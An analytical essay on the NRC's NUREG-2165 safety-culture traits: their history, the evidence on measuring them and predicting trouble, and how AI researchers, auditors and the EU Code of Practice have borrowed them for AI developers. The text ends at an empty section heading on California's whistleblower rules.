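# NUREG-2165, the nuclear industry's common language for safety culture, as a template for AI developers

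## How the NRC and the nuclear industry agreed on ten traits, 1989 to 2014

NUREG-2165, *Safety Culture Common Language*, is a March 2014 reference document from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors. It describes a healthy safety culture at a nuclear plant in ten traits and forty attributes. NRC staff developed the list with the industry they regulate, chiefly the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which the industry sets its own standards and reviews plants, and the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. Most of the attributes concern not equipment but how people report problems, argue about them and make decisions, so a company that trains the most capable AI models might consider borrowing them.

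The NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) defines safety culture as the core values and behaviors that come from a shared commitment by leaders and individuals to put safety above competing goals, so as to protect people and the environment. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in 1986, in a report on the review meeting that followed the Chernobyl accident. Writers on nuclear safety adopted it without settling what it meant. The agency's director general acknowledged this in the foreword to the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), and added that there was no guidance on how to assess safety culture. The advisory group answered that qualities such as a questioning attitude are intangible but leave tangible signs, which an assessor can use to test for the underlying qualities. The group also expected managers to respond to any such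 description by insisting that they already did all of this.

### From Peach Bottom to the 2011 policy statement

The NRC's own history of safety culture begins with Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors, where the agency confirmed in March 1987 that control room staff had been asleep or otherwise inattentive on duty. There had been earlier warnings. In June 1985 an inspector saw an operator sitting at a reactor's control panel with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. The operator denied being asleep and said he was trying to make the inspector think he was. In February 1988 Thomas Murley, who directed the NRC's reactor office, testified to Maryland's members of Congress that the operators' conduct was pervasive and had gone on for some time, and that both shift supervisors and department managers knew about it. The agency later released his testimony together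 with Gutierrez (1987), *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room*, a memo in which an NRC lawyer passed on a third-hand claim that an inspector had also dozed there.

The NRC ordered both reactors into cold shutdown on March 31, 1987. The problems it listed in the same file extended well above the control room. Corporate managers had discouraged the plant's quality assurance group from finding fault with management, and plant managers had discouraged staff from passing problems upward. In January 1989 the Commission issued a policy statement on the conduct of plant operations. It stressed the personal dedication and accountability of everyone whose work affects safety and made management responsible for fostering a safety culture at each plant.

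The NRC's second policy statement, *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996), dealt with the treatment of people who speak up. NUREG-2165 presents it as a response to retaliation against whistleblowers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut, but the agency's files show a longer history. NRC staff began to reassess how the agency protected people who made allegations in July 1993, and Taylor (1996), in *Policy Statement, "Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry"*, traced the statement to a recommendation that the Commission approved in June 1994. Some of the gravest findings about Millstone came only after the statement was issued in May 1996. That October, the NRC (1996) published a review attributing the plant's continuing problems with employee concerns to its work environment and management failures, and ordered the owner to hire an independent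 third party to oversee the remedy. In April 1999, the NRC (1999) took enforcement action against the operating company and a former vice president for discriminating against three employees who had raised safety concerns.

The lasting product of the 1996 statement was the idea of a safety-conscious work environment, a workplace where people feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. According to the NRC's *Safety Conscious Work Environment*, which summarizes the statement, managers must also review a concern promptly, rank it by its possible safety significance, resolve it and tell the person who raised it what happened.

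In 2002, corrosion was found in the steel head of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and investigators named weaknesses in safety culture as a root cause. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) groups Davis-Besse with Millstone as plants where a chilled work environment led to severe safety problems. For the regulator, Davis-Besse linked culture to the physical condition of a reactor, which Peach Bottom, where the operators were the problem, had not done.

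The industry and the regulator responded separately. INPO published eight principles for a strong nuclear safety culture in 2004. In 2006 the NRC added safety culture to its Reactor Oversight Process, the program for inspecting and rating operating reactors. It revised three areas that cut across all inspection subjects (human performance, problem identification and resolution, and the safety-conscious work environment). It also linked culture to the Action Matrix, a table that sorts plants into columns by performance, with more inspection for worse performance. A plant that fell into the "degraded cornerstone" column could now face a decision on whether its culture needed a specific evaluation. In the next column down, NRC staff would review the plant's own culture assessment and independently conduct another. In 2009 the industry added NEI 09-07, a voluntary process for monitoring and improving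 culture at its plants, with INPO's principles as the framework.

Meanwhile, in 2008, the Commission had asked its staff to extend the policy to security and to all NRC license holders, including hospitals and industrial radiographers. One case behind the request involved security officers sleeping in a "ready room" at a nuclear plant. At a workshop in February 2010, a panel drawn from license holders, INPO, NEI and the public agreed on the definition quoted above and on eight traits. NRC staff thought the list did not address complacency. Some months later, an INPO study found strong support among plant personnel for a trait called Questioning Attitude, and the staff added it as the ninth.

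The resulting policy statement of June 2011 defines a trait as a pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving that emphasizes safety, especially when safety conflicts with production, schedule or cost. The Commission wrote that the NRC would not monitor or trend anyone's values, that the list was not exhaustive, and that the traits had not been developed for inspection. The statement is not enforceable. The Commission could have written a rule, but said that a policy statement was the more effective way to engage the people concerned. *NRC and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum, 2014) argues that the agency had gone on record that positive safety cultures are "swell" while requiring no plant owner to have one. That is accurate about the policy statement, but NRC regulations already banned retaliation.

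### One vocabulary out of three

By this time plant staff had to work with several descriptions of safety culture. The NRC's *Developing Common Safety Culture Principles/Characteristics/Traits*, a handout for one of the policy workshops, lists eight NRC characteristics beside eight INPO principles and five IAEA attributes. NRC inspectors used another scheme with thirteen components. An NRC matrix comparing those components with INPO's principles shows that the two schemes grouped similar rules differently. INPO put the rule that personnel do not proceed in the face of uncertainty under its principle on the questioning attitude, while the NRC put nearly the same words under "work practices," next to pre-job briefings and fitness for duty. A manager who wanted to compare the company's self-assessment with an inspection report first had to match the categories in one to those in the other.

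INPO acknowledged in *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) that its terms for defining safety culture, meant for leaders, and the NRC's, meant for regulation, had together confused people at the plants about its essential elements. The industry had asked for a shared vocabulary before the 2011 statement existed, but the NRC put off the request until the statement was done.

Four public workshops followed. In December 2011 a panel from INPO, NEI, the NRC's four regional offices and several headquarters offices sorted the existing terms and examples by affinity diagramming, a method in which a group clusters similar items and identifies the themes they share. The panel used the policy statement's nine traits as the main headings and added a tenth, decision making, which it judged equally important. INPO's fourth principle in 2004 had already been "Decision-making reflects safety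 first", and decision-making was also one of the NRC's thirteen components. The 2010 panel, which needed a list that would suit a one-person licensee as well as a reactor, had dropped it as a separate heading.

In April 2012 the panelists divided the ten traits into forty attributes. They spent the last two workshops, in November 2012 and January 2013, on examples of behavior and a glossary. The slides for the final meeting, the NRC's *Nuclear Safety Culture Common Language* (2013), give two criteria for each draft example, a clear description of its attribute and no overlap with other attributes. Notes in the margins mark suspected duplicates. Some changes were substantive. In the draft examples for evaluating a problem, for instance, staff looked for underlying organizational causes, and the final version adds causes in the safety culture itself.

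INPO published the same ten traits and forty attributes in its own document of December 2012, grouped under individual commitment, management commitment and management systems. The two texts differ in places. For example, INPO's attribute on training calls for high quality and high standards, while the NRC's adds the transfer of knowledge between workers. The 2011 policy statement refers to a "positive" safety culture and INPO's 2004 principles to a "strong" one, but both later documents use "healthy." INPO said it chose its new title to align with the NRC's terminology. The NRC gave no reason for its change and still uses "positive" in a few examples, so "positive" and "healthy" are best read as synonyms.

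### The ten traits and forty attributes

The table lists the traits in the NRC's order, with the subject of each attribute paraphrased. Each attribute's code is the trait's abbreviation followed by a number, so LA.3 is the third attribute under leadership.

| Trait | Number of attributes | Meaning | Subjects of the attributes, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership Safety Values and Actions (LA) | 8 | Leaders show commitment to safety in what they decide and do | Adequate staff and equipment; leaders' presence where work happens; incentives and sanctions; business priorities; handling of change; clear roles; constant scrutiny; leaders' own conduct |
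| Problem Identification and Resolution (PI) | 4 | People find, evaluate and correct safety problems promptly, in proportion to their significance | Reporting; evaluation of causes; correction; search for trends |
| Personal Accountability (PA) | 3 | Everyone takes personal responsibility for safety | Standards; ownership of one's job; teamwork |
| Work Processes (WP) | 4 | The organization plans and controls work so as to maintain safety | Management of work; design margins; documents; adherence to procedures |
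| Continuous Learning (CL) | 4 | The organization seeks and uses chances to learn about safety | Operating experience; self-assessment; comparison with others; training |
| Environment for Raising Concerns (RC) | 2 | Staff feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of reprisal | Policy against retaliation; alternate channel for concerns |
| Effective Safety Communication (CO) | 4 | Communication keeps its focus on safety | Communication during work; reasons for decisions; free flow of information; expectations |
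| Respectful Work Environment (WE) | 4 | Trust and respect run through the organization | Respect; openness to differing opinions; trust; fair settlement of conflicts |
| Questioning Attitude (QA) | 4 | Individuals resist complacency and keep challenging present conditions, to catch discrepancies before they cause error | Special hazards of the technology; stopping at the unknown; challenging assumptions; expecting mistakes |
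| Decision Making (DM) | 3 | Decisions that affect safety are systematic, rigorous and thorough | Consistent process; conservative bias; one accountable person |

The glossary defines "individuals" as everyone at every level, including executives and contractors, and "leaders" as anyone who influences or coaches others. An attribute that begins with "individuals" therefore applies to the chief executive as much as to the technician.

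DM.2, Conservative Bias, shows how the three levels fit together. The trait above it requires only that decisions affecting safety be systematic, rigorous and thorough, and a company could satisfy that with a very careful argument for taking a risk. Under DM.2, such an argument is not enough, because people should "emphasize prudent choices over those that are simply allowable" and establish that an action is safe before going ahead, instead of waiting for proof that it is unsafe before stopping. If engineers cannot tell whether a worn component will last until the next scheduled outage, for example, their uncertainty is a reason to shut down the reactor, even without proof that running it is dangerous.

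The six examples describe what people at each level do. Managers use conservative assumptions when unscheduled jobs come up, and act in good time on degraded equipment. Leaders take extra care when information is incomplete and consider long-term consequences. Executives and senior managers reinforce the expectation that operators will shut the reactor down when procedures require it, when the safety margin has shrunk unacceptably or when the reactor's condition is uncertain. Individuals do not talk themselves into an assumption to finish a task. DM.2 is also the clearest case of the merger, because the panel combined the distinction between "allowable" and prudent choices from INPO's 2004 principles with the rule about the burden of proof from the NRC's existing inspection components.

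Four other attributes deserve a closer look.

LA.3 requires leaders to align incentives, sanctions and rewards with safety policy. In the examples, managers reward people who identify safety issues, and consider whether disciplining someone will frighten colleagues into silence (a "chilling effect"). The weak spot is executive pay, which none of the five examples mentions, though the attribute is broad enough to include it. In its 2004 principles, INPO expected incentive programs for senior management to favor long-term performance and safety, and in the 2011 policy statement the Commission warned that monetary incentives could work against a safe decision.

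PI.1 concerns the corrective action program, the plant's system for recording problems, ranking them by safety significance, finding their causes and tracking fixes. The organization must set a low threshold for entries, so that staff report near misses and minor deviations as well as failures. Each entry must be detailed enough for someone else to rank and assign the problem. The low threshold also supports PI.4, under which analysts look for common causes across the accumulated entries, because they could not do this with a record of major events alone.

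RC.2 covers cases where the manager who should hear a concern is the source of it. The organization runs a second channel, outside line management's influence, where people can raise safety issues in confidence and get a timely answer from someone competent to judge them. RC.2 calls for this channel at every plant, whereas the NRC's earlier component required an alternative process to be independent and accessible only if a plant had one.

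Under QA.2, individuals stop when conditions are uncertain and evaluate the risk before they go on. In one of its examples, staff who see an abnormal reading should investigate it before work continues rather than assume the instrument is faulty. Work also stops if a procedure is unclear or cannot be performed as written. DM.2 is similar but covers how people weigh decisions, while QA.2 applies to a worker who notices something odd in the middle of a job. In an example under LA.8, leaders support personnel who stop plant activities for safety reasons.

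### A description with no legal force and no score

The foreword to NUREG-2165 states that NRC staff developed the information solely for informational purposes and that it is not a statement of policy. Legally binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licenses and orders, not in the NUREG series. NUREG-2165 therefore ranks below the 2011 policy statement, which is also not binding. The abstract calls it "a suggested common language," agreed between NRC staff and the industry. NUREG-2165 anticipates revision as research on safety culture continues.

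On January 1, 2014, the NRC began using parts of the common language as its labels for the causes of inspection findings. Frahm, an NRC engineer, presented this as a change of wording, not substance, in *Singing From the Same Safety Culture Song Sheet* (2014). But one of Frahm's examples drops the licensee's half of a duty. The old text had the licensee define and communicate what it expected on following procedures, and had personnel follow them. The new text reads "Individuals follow processes, procedures, and work instructions," although attributes on leadership and communication cover some of what was removed. A reader who commented on the post had a broader worry, that the NRC might learn the industry's language so well that it forgot it worked for the public.

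The panel agreed on a description of exemplary behavior. NUREG-2165 contains no scale, trait weights or scoring method. It does not specify how many of the forty attributes a plant may lack before its culture counts as unhealthy, or how an assessor should distinguish a plant where people stop when uncertain from one where they only know they should.

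## Whether such traits can be measured and predict trouble, 2010 to 2026

NUREG-2165 provides no score, so the evidence on whether safety culture can be measured, or used to predict trouble, comes from other efforts. INPO surveyed workers across the industry in 2010, before the common language existed. NRC inspectors have labeled the causes of their findings since 2006, and the agency tracks the labels each plant accumulates.

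### The 2010 survey of plant workers

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared the INPO survey with performance records from 63 sites, 97% of the operating US plants. Morrow and Barnes worked for the NRC and Koves for INPO.

The survey began with 110 statements from sources that included INPO's 2004 principles, IAEA guidance and the NRC's inspection program. Workers rated each one on a seven-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Of the 6,333 people invited, 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per site. The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. They found nine groups, or factors, in half of the sample. They dropped 50 statements that were repetitive, confusing or weakly related to the others, and confirmed on the other half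 that the remaining 60 fitted the nine factors adequately.

Some of the factors share a name with a trait in the common language, but their contents differ. For example, the sample statement for questioning attitude is that personnel "promptly identify and report conditions that can affect nuclear safety," which in NUREG-2165 belongs under problem identification. The study therefore tested factors that closely resemble the ten traits but are not identical to them.

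Morrow and colleagues averaged the survey answers at each site and correlated the averages with eleven measures of performance, first for 2010 and then for 2011. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other. The table shows how the overall survey score correlated with eight of the eleven measures. A negative number means sites with better scores tended to have fewer problems, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

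| Measure | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −.37* | −.27* |
| Safety allegations made to the NRC | −.21 | −.36* |
| Inspection findings with a culture-related label | −.39* | −.20 |
| Action Matrix column | −.23 | −.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −.27* | −.45* |
| Human error rate | −.36* | −.22 |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −.11 | −.31* |
| Workplace accident rate | .01 | −.25 |

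The survey score accounts for about 14% of the variation between sites in unplanned shutdowns in 2010 and 7% in 2011, the year after the survey. The 7% is uncertain because, with 63 sites, the 95% confidence interval around the 2011 correlation of −.27 runs from about −.49 to −.02.

The researchers computed 220 correlations, comparing the total score and nine factors with eleven measures in each of two years. Chance alone would make about eleven significant. Nearly a hundred were, so the pattern is very unlikely to be luck. But the factors overlap so heavily that these are far from a hundred separate confirmations. Management commitment, for instance, correlates .98 with the total score, which makes the two almost the same measurement. The survey can support the claim that workers' overall view of safety at their plant is correlated with the plant's performance, but it gives much weaker support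 to any claim about one factor and one outcome.

The overlap also distorts the follow-up analysis, in which Morrow and colleagues entered all nine factors together. The factors accounted for 48% of the variation in allegations in 2011. But with the other factors held constant, sites where workers thought safety took priority over production had more allegations, which makes little sense except as a side effect of the factors being nearly interchangeable. For unplanned shutdowns in 2011, the nine factors explained about 6% of the variation after adjustment for the number of factors, and the result was not significant.

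The timing of the survey is another problem. It ran from June to August 2010, while the 2010 performance figures cover the whole year, so workers may have rated their managers lower because of trouble at the plant that spring. The 2011 figures only partly avoid this, because a plant in trouble one year is often in trouble the next, and the researchers did not check whether the survey predicted 2011 performance any better than the 2010 record would have. They called their findings exploratory and said that correlations from a single survey could not establish cause.

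Personal responsibility, one of the weaker factors, offers a lesson for anyone planning a similar survey. It included statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns," averaged 6.54 out of 7, and correlated with hardly any measure of performance. Almost everyone reports a strong sense of personal duty, at good plants and bad ones. The researchers learned more from questions about managers and coworkers. Even so, they knew of no established threshold at which a score becomes unhealthy.

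### From one finding to a cross-cutting issue

The NRC had already decided against surveys as a regulatory tool. In 2004, after Davis-Besse, the Commission told its staff not to survey plant employees and to rely instead on inspectors' observations and other information the agency already had (McKenna, 2023, *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review*). The Commission also rejected a safety culture regulation and a separate routine inspection of safety culture.

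Lochbaum's complaint that the NRC expects a good safety culture without requiring one stems from that choice. The Commission said it wanted to let inspectors rely on "more objective findings," and this reasoning has some merit. An inspector can show that a worker skipped a step in a procedure, but would have a hard time proving to a plant's lawyers that its executives do not value safety.

Inspectors therefore approached culture through its effects. From 2015 until the changes of 2026, the process worked as follows:

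1. An inspector finds that a plant has failed to meet a requirement or standard, for a reason it could have foreseen and corrected.
2. If the failure is more than minor, it becomes a finding. The NRC rates it Green (very low safety significance), White, Yellow or Red, and nearly all findings are Green.
3. The inspector chooses the cross-cutting aspect that best describes the main cause. There are 23: fourteen under Human Performance, six under Problem Identification and Resolution, and three under Safety Conscious Work Environment. If a worker did maintenance without an approved work order, for example, the label might be one for control of work.
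4. Twice a year, the NRC's regional office counts the plant's labels from the previous 12 months. Six findings with the same aspect make a cross-cutting theme. So do 20 findings anywhere in Human Performance, or 12 anywhere in Problem Identification and Resolution.
5. If the theme is still there in a third consecutive count, the office opens a cross-cutting issue. The 12-month periods overlap by half, so the three counts together cover two years.

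When an issue is open, the NRC sends the company a letter and does a follow-up inspection. If the issue persists, the NRC may ask the company to commission an assessment of its safety culture.

The third area, Safety Conscious Work Environment, follows different rules, under which a single finding can be enough for a theme. McKenna counted only three findings with that label in 15 years. Workers' fear of raising concerns seldom leaves evidence that an inspector can write up as a broken requirement, and the NRC learns about most such cases from people who contact it directly.

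Before 2015, four findings with the same aspect counted as a theme, and the regional office then judged whether the company was doing enough about it. NRC staff who reviewed that system in 2014 thought the threshold was too low to give plants time to respond. They also found no correlation between open issues and a plant's position in the Action Matrix. Some companies had carried issues through several assessments without meaningful action. The NRC raised the threshold to six findings and removed the regional office's judgment from the process.

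Themes then became rare. In *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, Gavrilas (2025), then the NRC's executive director for operations, reported that since 2015 there had been 6 themes for a single aspect and 12 for a whole area. The old threshold of four would have produced 89. Only two themes lasted long enough to become issues. Gavrilas noted that half of the 89 would have lasted only one assessment period, and concluded that plants were correcting themselves without the agency's help.

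Some probably were. But a plant that happens to collect four similar labels in one year will usually collect fewer in the next, whether or not anyone acts. The number of green findings also fell by almost 75% between 2015 and 2020. McKenna's team attributed this largely to a change in how the NRC screened out minor problems, and did not think that better plant performance or safety culture readily explained it.

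### The 2023 effectiveness review

McKenna's team of NRC staff examined the years 2007 to 2021 to see whether the program did what the Commission wanted. Their statistical test began with plants in Column 1 of the Action Matrix, which receive only routine inspection. Of the plants with 14 or more Human Performance labels in a year, 42% moved to a column with more oversight the following year, compared with 18% of the others. For plants with six or more Problem Identification and Resolution labels, the figures were 43% and 17%.

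Plants with high counts were more than twice as likely to decline, though most did not. This is a better forecast than the 2010 survey could offer, but it may have little to do with culture. Inspectors attached a label to about 80% of Green findings every year, so a plant with many labels nearly always had many findings. The team did not report whether the labels added anything to a plain count of findings, which might have predicted decline equally well.

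The two sides of the comparison are not fully independent either, since NRC inspectors both assign the labels and write many of the more serious findings that move a plant to another column. The team raised a similar possibility, that the NRC's existing worries about a plant's culture might have influenced close decisions about whether to send a special inspection after an event.

The case histories are stronger evidence of what the program failed to do. Since 2006, five plants had reached Column 4, the last column before the NRC bars a plant from operating: Palo Verde, Browns Ferry, Fort Calhoun, Arkansas Nuclear One and Pilgrim. In every case the team reviewed, the program's failure to bring about early action on culture had contributed to the plant reaching Column 4. At Browns Ferry, the NRC had kept cross-cutting issues open for a long time and used every option the program allowed, without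 lasting improvement. At Pilgrim, inspectors identified two themes, but the regional office followed the rules and decided that neither amounted to a cross-cutting issue.

The NRC's own culture assessments in Column 4 follow a separate procedure, IP 95003.02. The agency bases its conclusions about culture on assessments by qualified staff and treats labels only as a possible sign of trouble. At Arkansas Nuclear One, the inspectors' concerns led the company to analyze together all the culture weaknesses that its earlier investigations had found. The company concluded that management had lacked an adequate, explicit focus on safety culture. McKenna's team judged these assessments highly effective because none of the five plants had since returned to Column 3 or 4. That evidence is thin because it covers only five plants, each had other intensive inspection at the same time, and Fort Calhoun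 and Pilgrim have since closed permanently.

The team rated the program "partially effective" for plants in Columns 1 and 2, where a warning would be most useful. Grand Gulf, in Mississippi, shows the gap. Inspectors recorded concerns about its culture as early as 2016. It had an unusually high number of Human Performance labels and a theme, but never an issue. It then had three White results in one area of safety within four years, followed by a Yellow one in 2020. Until 2015, two White results in the same area had been enough to put a plant in Column 3, where the NRC can evaluate its culture itself, but the threshold had since risen to three. Some NRC staff and managers disagreed that this was a gap, and argued that the Commission had deliberately raised the threshold for all significant oversight, including oversight of culture.

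The team proposed that the NRC train inspectors better, have the option of evaluating culture independently at Column 2 plants, and widen its procedure for following up on fear of retaliation to cover all of safety culture. One version of the last idea was a culture assessment at every plant every two or three years, taking 60 to 80 inspection hours. In the NRC's *Dispositioning of Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review Recommendations* (2023), the program office accepted the training and the wider procedure, and added a prompt for NRC managers to discuss culture with plants. It saw no need for the Column 2 change and did not adopt regular assessments. Two years later, the July 2021 version of the follow-up procedure was still in force.

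### From 23 labels to three

In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to make its oversight more efficient, and a presidential order of May 2025 directed the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens. In June 2025 Gavrilas proposed that inspectors stop choosing among the 23 aspects and record only which of the three areas a finding belonged to.

The main argument was that choosing one aspect can be a matter of opinion, because many events have several causes. Inspectors and plant staff spent more time on that choice as a plant came close to a theme. Gavrilas acknowledged that a specific label gives a company something specific to investigate, and that a company given only an area might have to spend more to find the cause. Some outside stakeholders wanted to end the whole program. Gavrilas opposed that because nothing else in the Reactor Oversight Process tracked safety culture.

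NRC staff also considered labeling findings by the ten traits of NUREG-2165. They rejected the idea because inspectors would still have to agree on the right trait, and the staff estimated that choosing among ten traits would take about as much effort as choosing among the 23 old aspects. The three remaining areas have been in the Reactor Oversight Process since it began, well before the common language existed. Inspectors may still consult the old aspects when they choose an area, but the NRC no longer counts them.

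Gavrilas argued that areas were "a stronger indicator of programmatic or cultural issues" than single aspects, as suggested by area themes having appeared twice as often as aspect themes since 2015. But how often each kind of theme appears depends on where the NRC set the thresholds, so it doesn't show which is more accurate. If the NRC had required 30 Human Performance findings instead of 20, area themes would have been rarer but no less accurate. Gavrilas did not compare what happened afterward at the plants with the 12 area themes and those with the 6 aspect themes, which is the comparison needed to judge accuracy.

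The 2023 review gives some support for counting findings by area, since the counts it found predictive were for whole areas. But those counts were 14 and 6, well below the 20 and 12 needed for a theme. Gavrilas cited the result as a reason to keep the program, but described it as a finding about plants that had reached the theme thresholds, which hides this gap. A plant with 15 Human Performance findings in a year is in the group with more than double the risk, yet it has no theme. A plant with six findings that all point to the same failure, such as not following procedures, would once have had a theme but no longer does.

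The Commission approved the three labels on January 26, 2026. It also told staff to reconsider the thresholds or propose another objective way to identify a theme (Safford, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). The same decision ended the rule that several White results could move a plant into Column 3, which now requires a Yellow result. Under the new rule, Grand Gulf's three White results would have left it in Column 2 however long they stayed open. But in May the NRC (2026) added guidance that lets inspectors at Column 2 plants use the retaliation follow-up procedure when they come across a culture problem. This moves partway toward the proposal that the program office declined in 2023.

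Two months after the decision on labels, the Commission approved cutting routine inspection by about 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026). The staff argued in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) that plants had become safer. Events that could have led toward an accident had fallen by about 60% over 25 years, and unplanned shutdowns by about half. King gave less weight to Green findings because their number had depended partly on how inspectors interpreted the threshold for a minor problem. The NRC also tightened that threshold, despite a formal objection from within its staff that it has not made public. The new screening rules took effect on May 18, 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process*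 (2026), and the NRC (2026) expects them to produce fewer findings of very low significance.

Those findings make up nearly all themes. If they fell in proportion to inspection hours, a plant that would once have had 20 Human Performance findings in a year would have about 12, even if nobody there behaved differently. The assessment rules that the NRC (2026) issued on May 14 keep the thresholds at 20 and 12, and the NRC's list of manual chapters still showed that version as current in September.

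## What AI researchers and lawmakers have taken from nuclear safety culture, 2022 to 2026

AI researchers and lawmakers have borrowed the idea of safety culture from nuclear power, but no AI developer, regulator or research paper appears to have adopted the forty attributes of NUREG-2165 or INPO's matching version. The closest example is *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025), which cites a 2012 INPO document on the nuclear industry's culture of safety. However, its subject is the use of AI inside that industry, not the companies that build AI.

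In 2023, AI safety researchers who wanted AI companies to develop a safety culture said it included leaders' commitment to safety, personal responsibility for it, open discussion without fear of retribution, and a questioning attitude. They took the questioning attitude almost word for word from the NRC's 2011 policy statement and the rest from a National Research Council report on the Fukushima accident. All of these match the headings of traits in NUREG-2165, but they leave out the detail under those headings. For example, an AI company would learn that its staff should question their assumptions, but would not learn the rule in QA.2 that staff stop work when a procedure is unclear. The researchers also wanted staff to have a security mindset and examine a system as an attacker would, which is not among the traits in NUREG-2165.

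Others pointed out the same year that AI companies lacked conditions that had helped safety culture develop in other industries. Reactor operators work beside the hazard, broadly agree on what it is, and prepare for it with checklists and drills. AI staff disagree about which risks are real, and much of the harm would fall on other people, perhaps years later. Many AI staff come from universities, where few researchers expect their work to hurt anyone, or from startups that prize speed. Of these obstacles, the lack of routine safety procedures has shrunk most since then. For instance, companies that sign the EU's code of practice agree to evaluate models at set points during development and to report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

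### Culture as evidence for regulators and auditors

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes making safety culture part of the evidence that AI developers give a regulator. The regulator would set a maximum acceptable probability for each kind of catastrophe (1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, as an illustration), and the developer would have to show that it stays below the limit. Like DM.2, this puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. Most of the evidence would be technical, such as tests of a model's outputs and studies of its internal workings. The rest would cover the company's information security, its capacity to respond to emergencies and its safety culture.

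A developer might submit its own evidence of its safety culture or obtain "sufficiently high scores" from independent assessors. Wasil and colleagues take the IAEA's reviews as their model, in which assessors watch people work, read documents, interview and survey staff, and examine the organization's past decisions. They do not say what score would be high enough, and the 2010 survey of plant workers offers no threshold to borrow. The IAEA guide they cite is, judging by its title, meant for self-assessment rather than for grading a company that needs a regulator's permission. They also do not explain how a culture score would change an estimate such as 1 in 100,000, so a regulator could weigh the score in an overall judgment but could not include it in the calculation.

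*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information examine the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and governance. It treats culture as part of governance. The paper says auditors should find out who is responsible for what, how staff produce internal documents, and what incentives the writers face, because the answers indicate how far to trust everything else the company provides. Staff interviews might, for example, reveal a habit of cutting corners in one area that wouldn't show up in any written policy.

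Auditors examine culture more closely when the audit is meant to give more confidence. In a limited audit of a few weeks, they rely heavily on the company's own statements and interview key staff about reporting lines. A moderate audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors interview people in safety, security, policy and product teams to learn how those teams make decisions in practice, and read release checklists, escalation logs and decision records. Only the high-assurance audit, which lasts several years, includes a "safety culture assessment" by name. Its auditors could interview all relevant personnel and would have continuous access to internal communications about safety. Brundage and colleagues thought high-assurance audits might become possible in early 2027 if significant investment began soon. They found that outside assessments of safety culture at AI companies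 were still comparatively rare.

The NRC also saves its fullest culture assessments for a late stage, after a plant has performed poorly. Under the audit proposal, assessment would instead depend on how much assurance outsiders need, so a company's culture could be assessed before anything went wrong. Brundage and colleagues do not divide culture into traits when they describe this level, so auditors would have to choose what to look for.

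### The EU's measure on risk culture

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains the most detailed official text on culture at AI developers. The AI Act places legal duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk," roughly the makers of the most advanced models, and the Code describes one way to meet them. Companies need not sign the Code, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may show compliance by other appropriate means. The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026.

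In the European Commission's *AI Act Documents*, Measure 8.3 of the Code commits signatories to "promote a healthy risk culture" and gives seven examples of indicators. The table pairs each with its closest match in NUREG-2165. The matches come from comparing the two texts, not from the Code's drafters.

| Example indicator in Measure 8.3 | Closest match in NUREG-2165 |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | Leadership Safety Values and Actions; expectations (CO.4) |
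| People can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them | Openness to differing opinions (WE.2); challenging assumptions (QA.3) |
| Incentives and independence for risk staff discourage excessive risk-taking and biased assessments | Incentives (LA.3); no direct match for independence |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Environment for Raising Concerns; self-assessment (CL.2) |
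| Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | Reporting (PI.1); correction (PI.3); alternate channel (RC.2) |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year | Policy against retaliation (RC.1) |
| The company does not retaliate against anyone who gives authorities information about systemic risk that they reasonably believe is true | Policy against retaliation (RC.1) |

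Most of these indicators concern speaking up, the part of culture NRC inspectors were least able to document. It therefore makes sense for the Code to suggest surveys, even though the NRC rejected them for its own use. But the company conducts the survey itself, and Measure 8.3 does not require it to publish the results. Use of reporting channels is also hard to interpret, because a rise in reports could mean that staff trust the channel more or that they have more to report.

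Measure 8.3 calls for the people responsible for managing systemic risk to take a "reasoned and balanced approach" to it. It has no equivalent of DM.2, which calls for decisions to lean toward caution. The chapter's opening recitals invoke the precautionary principle, but the only practice they derive from it is that companies should consider trends in AI adoption and research when they identify risks. The measure's main commitment concerns only people with assigned responsibility for systemic risk, while the attributes in NUREG-2165 apply to everyone. Some nuclear attributes appear in the Code outside its description of culture. For example, management must oversee the allocation of staff, money and computing power to risk work, which resembles LA.1, and companies must analyze the root causes of serious incidents, as in PI.2.

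Because the indicators are only examples, joined by "and/or," a signatory could fall short on several and still argue that it promotes a healthy culture in other ways. A regulator that disagreed would have to prove what executives value, a problem the NRC has also faced. The wording has still spread. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included a heading on promoting a healthy risk culture in a sample safety framework for developers (METR, 2025).

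### California's whistleblower rules

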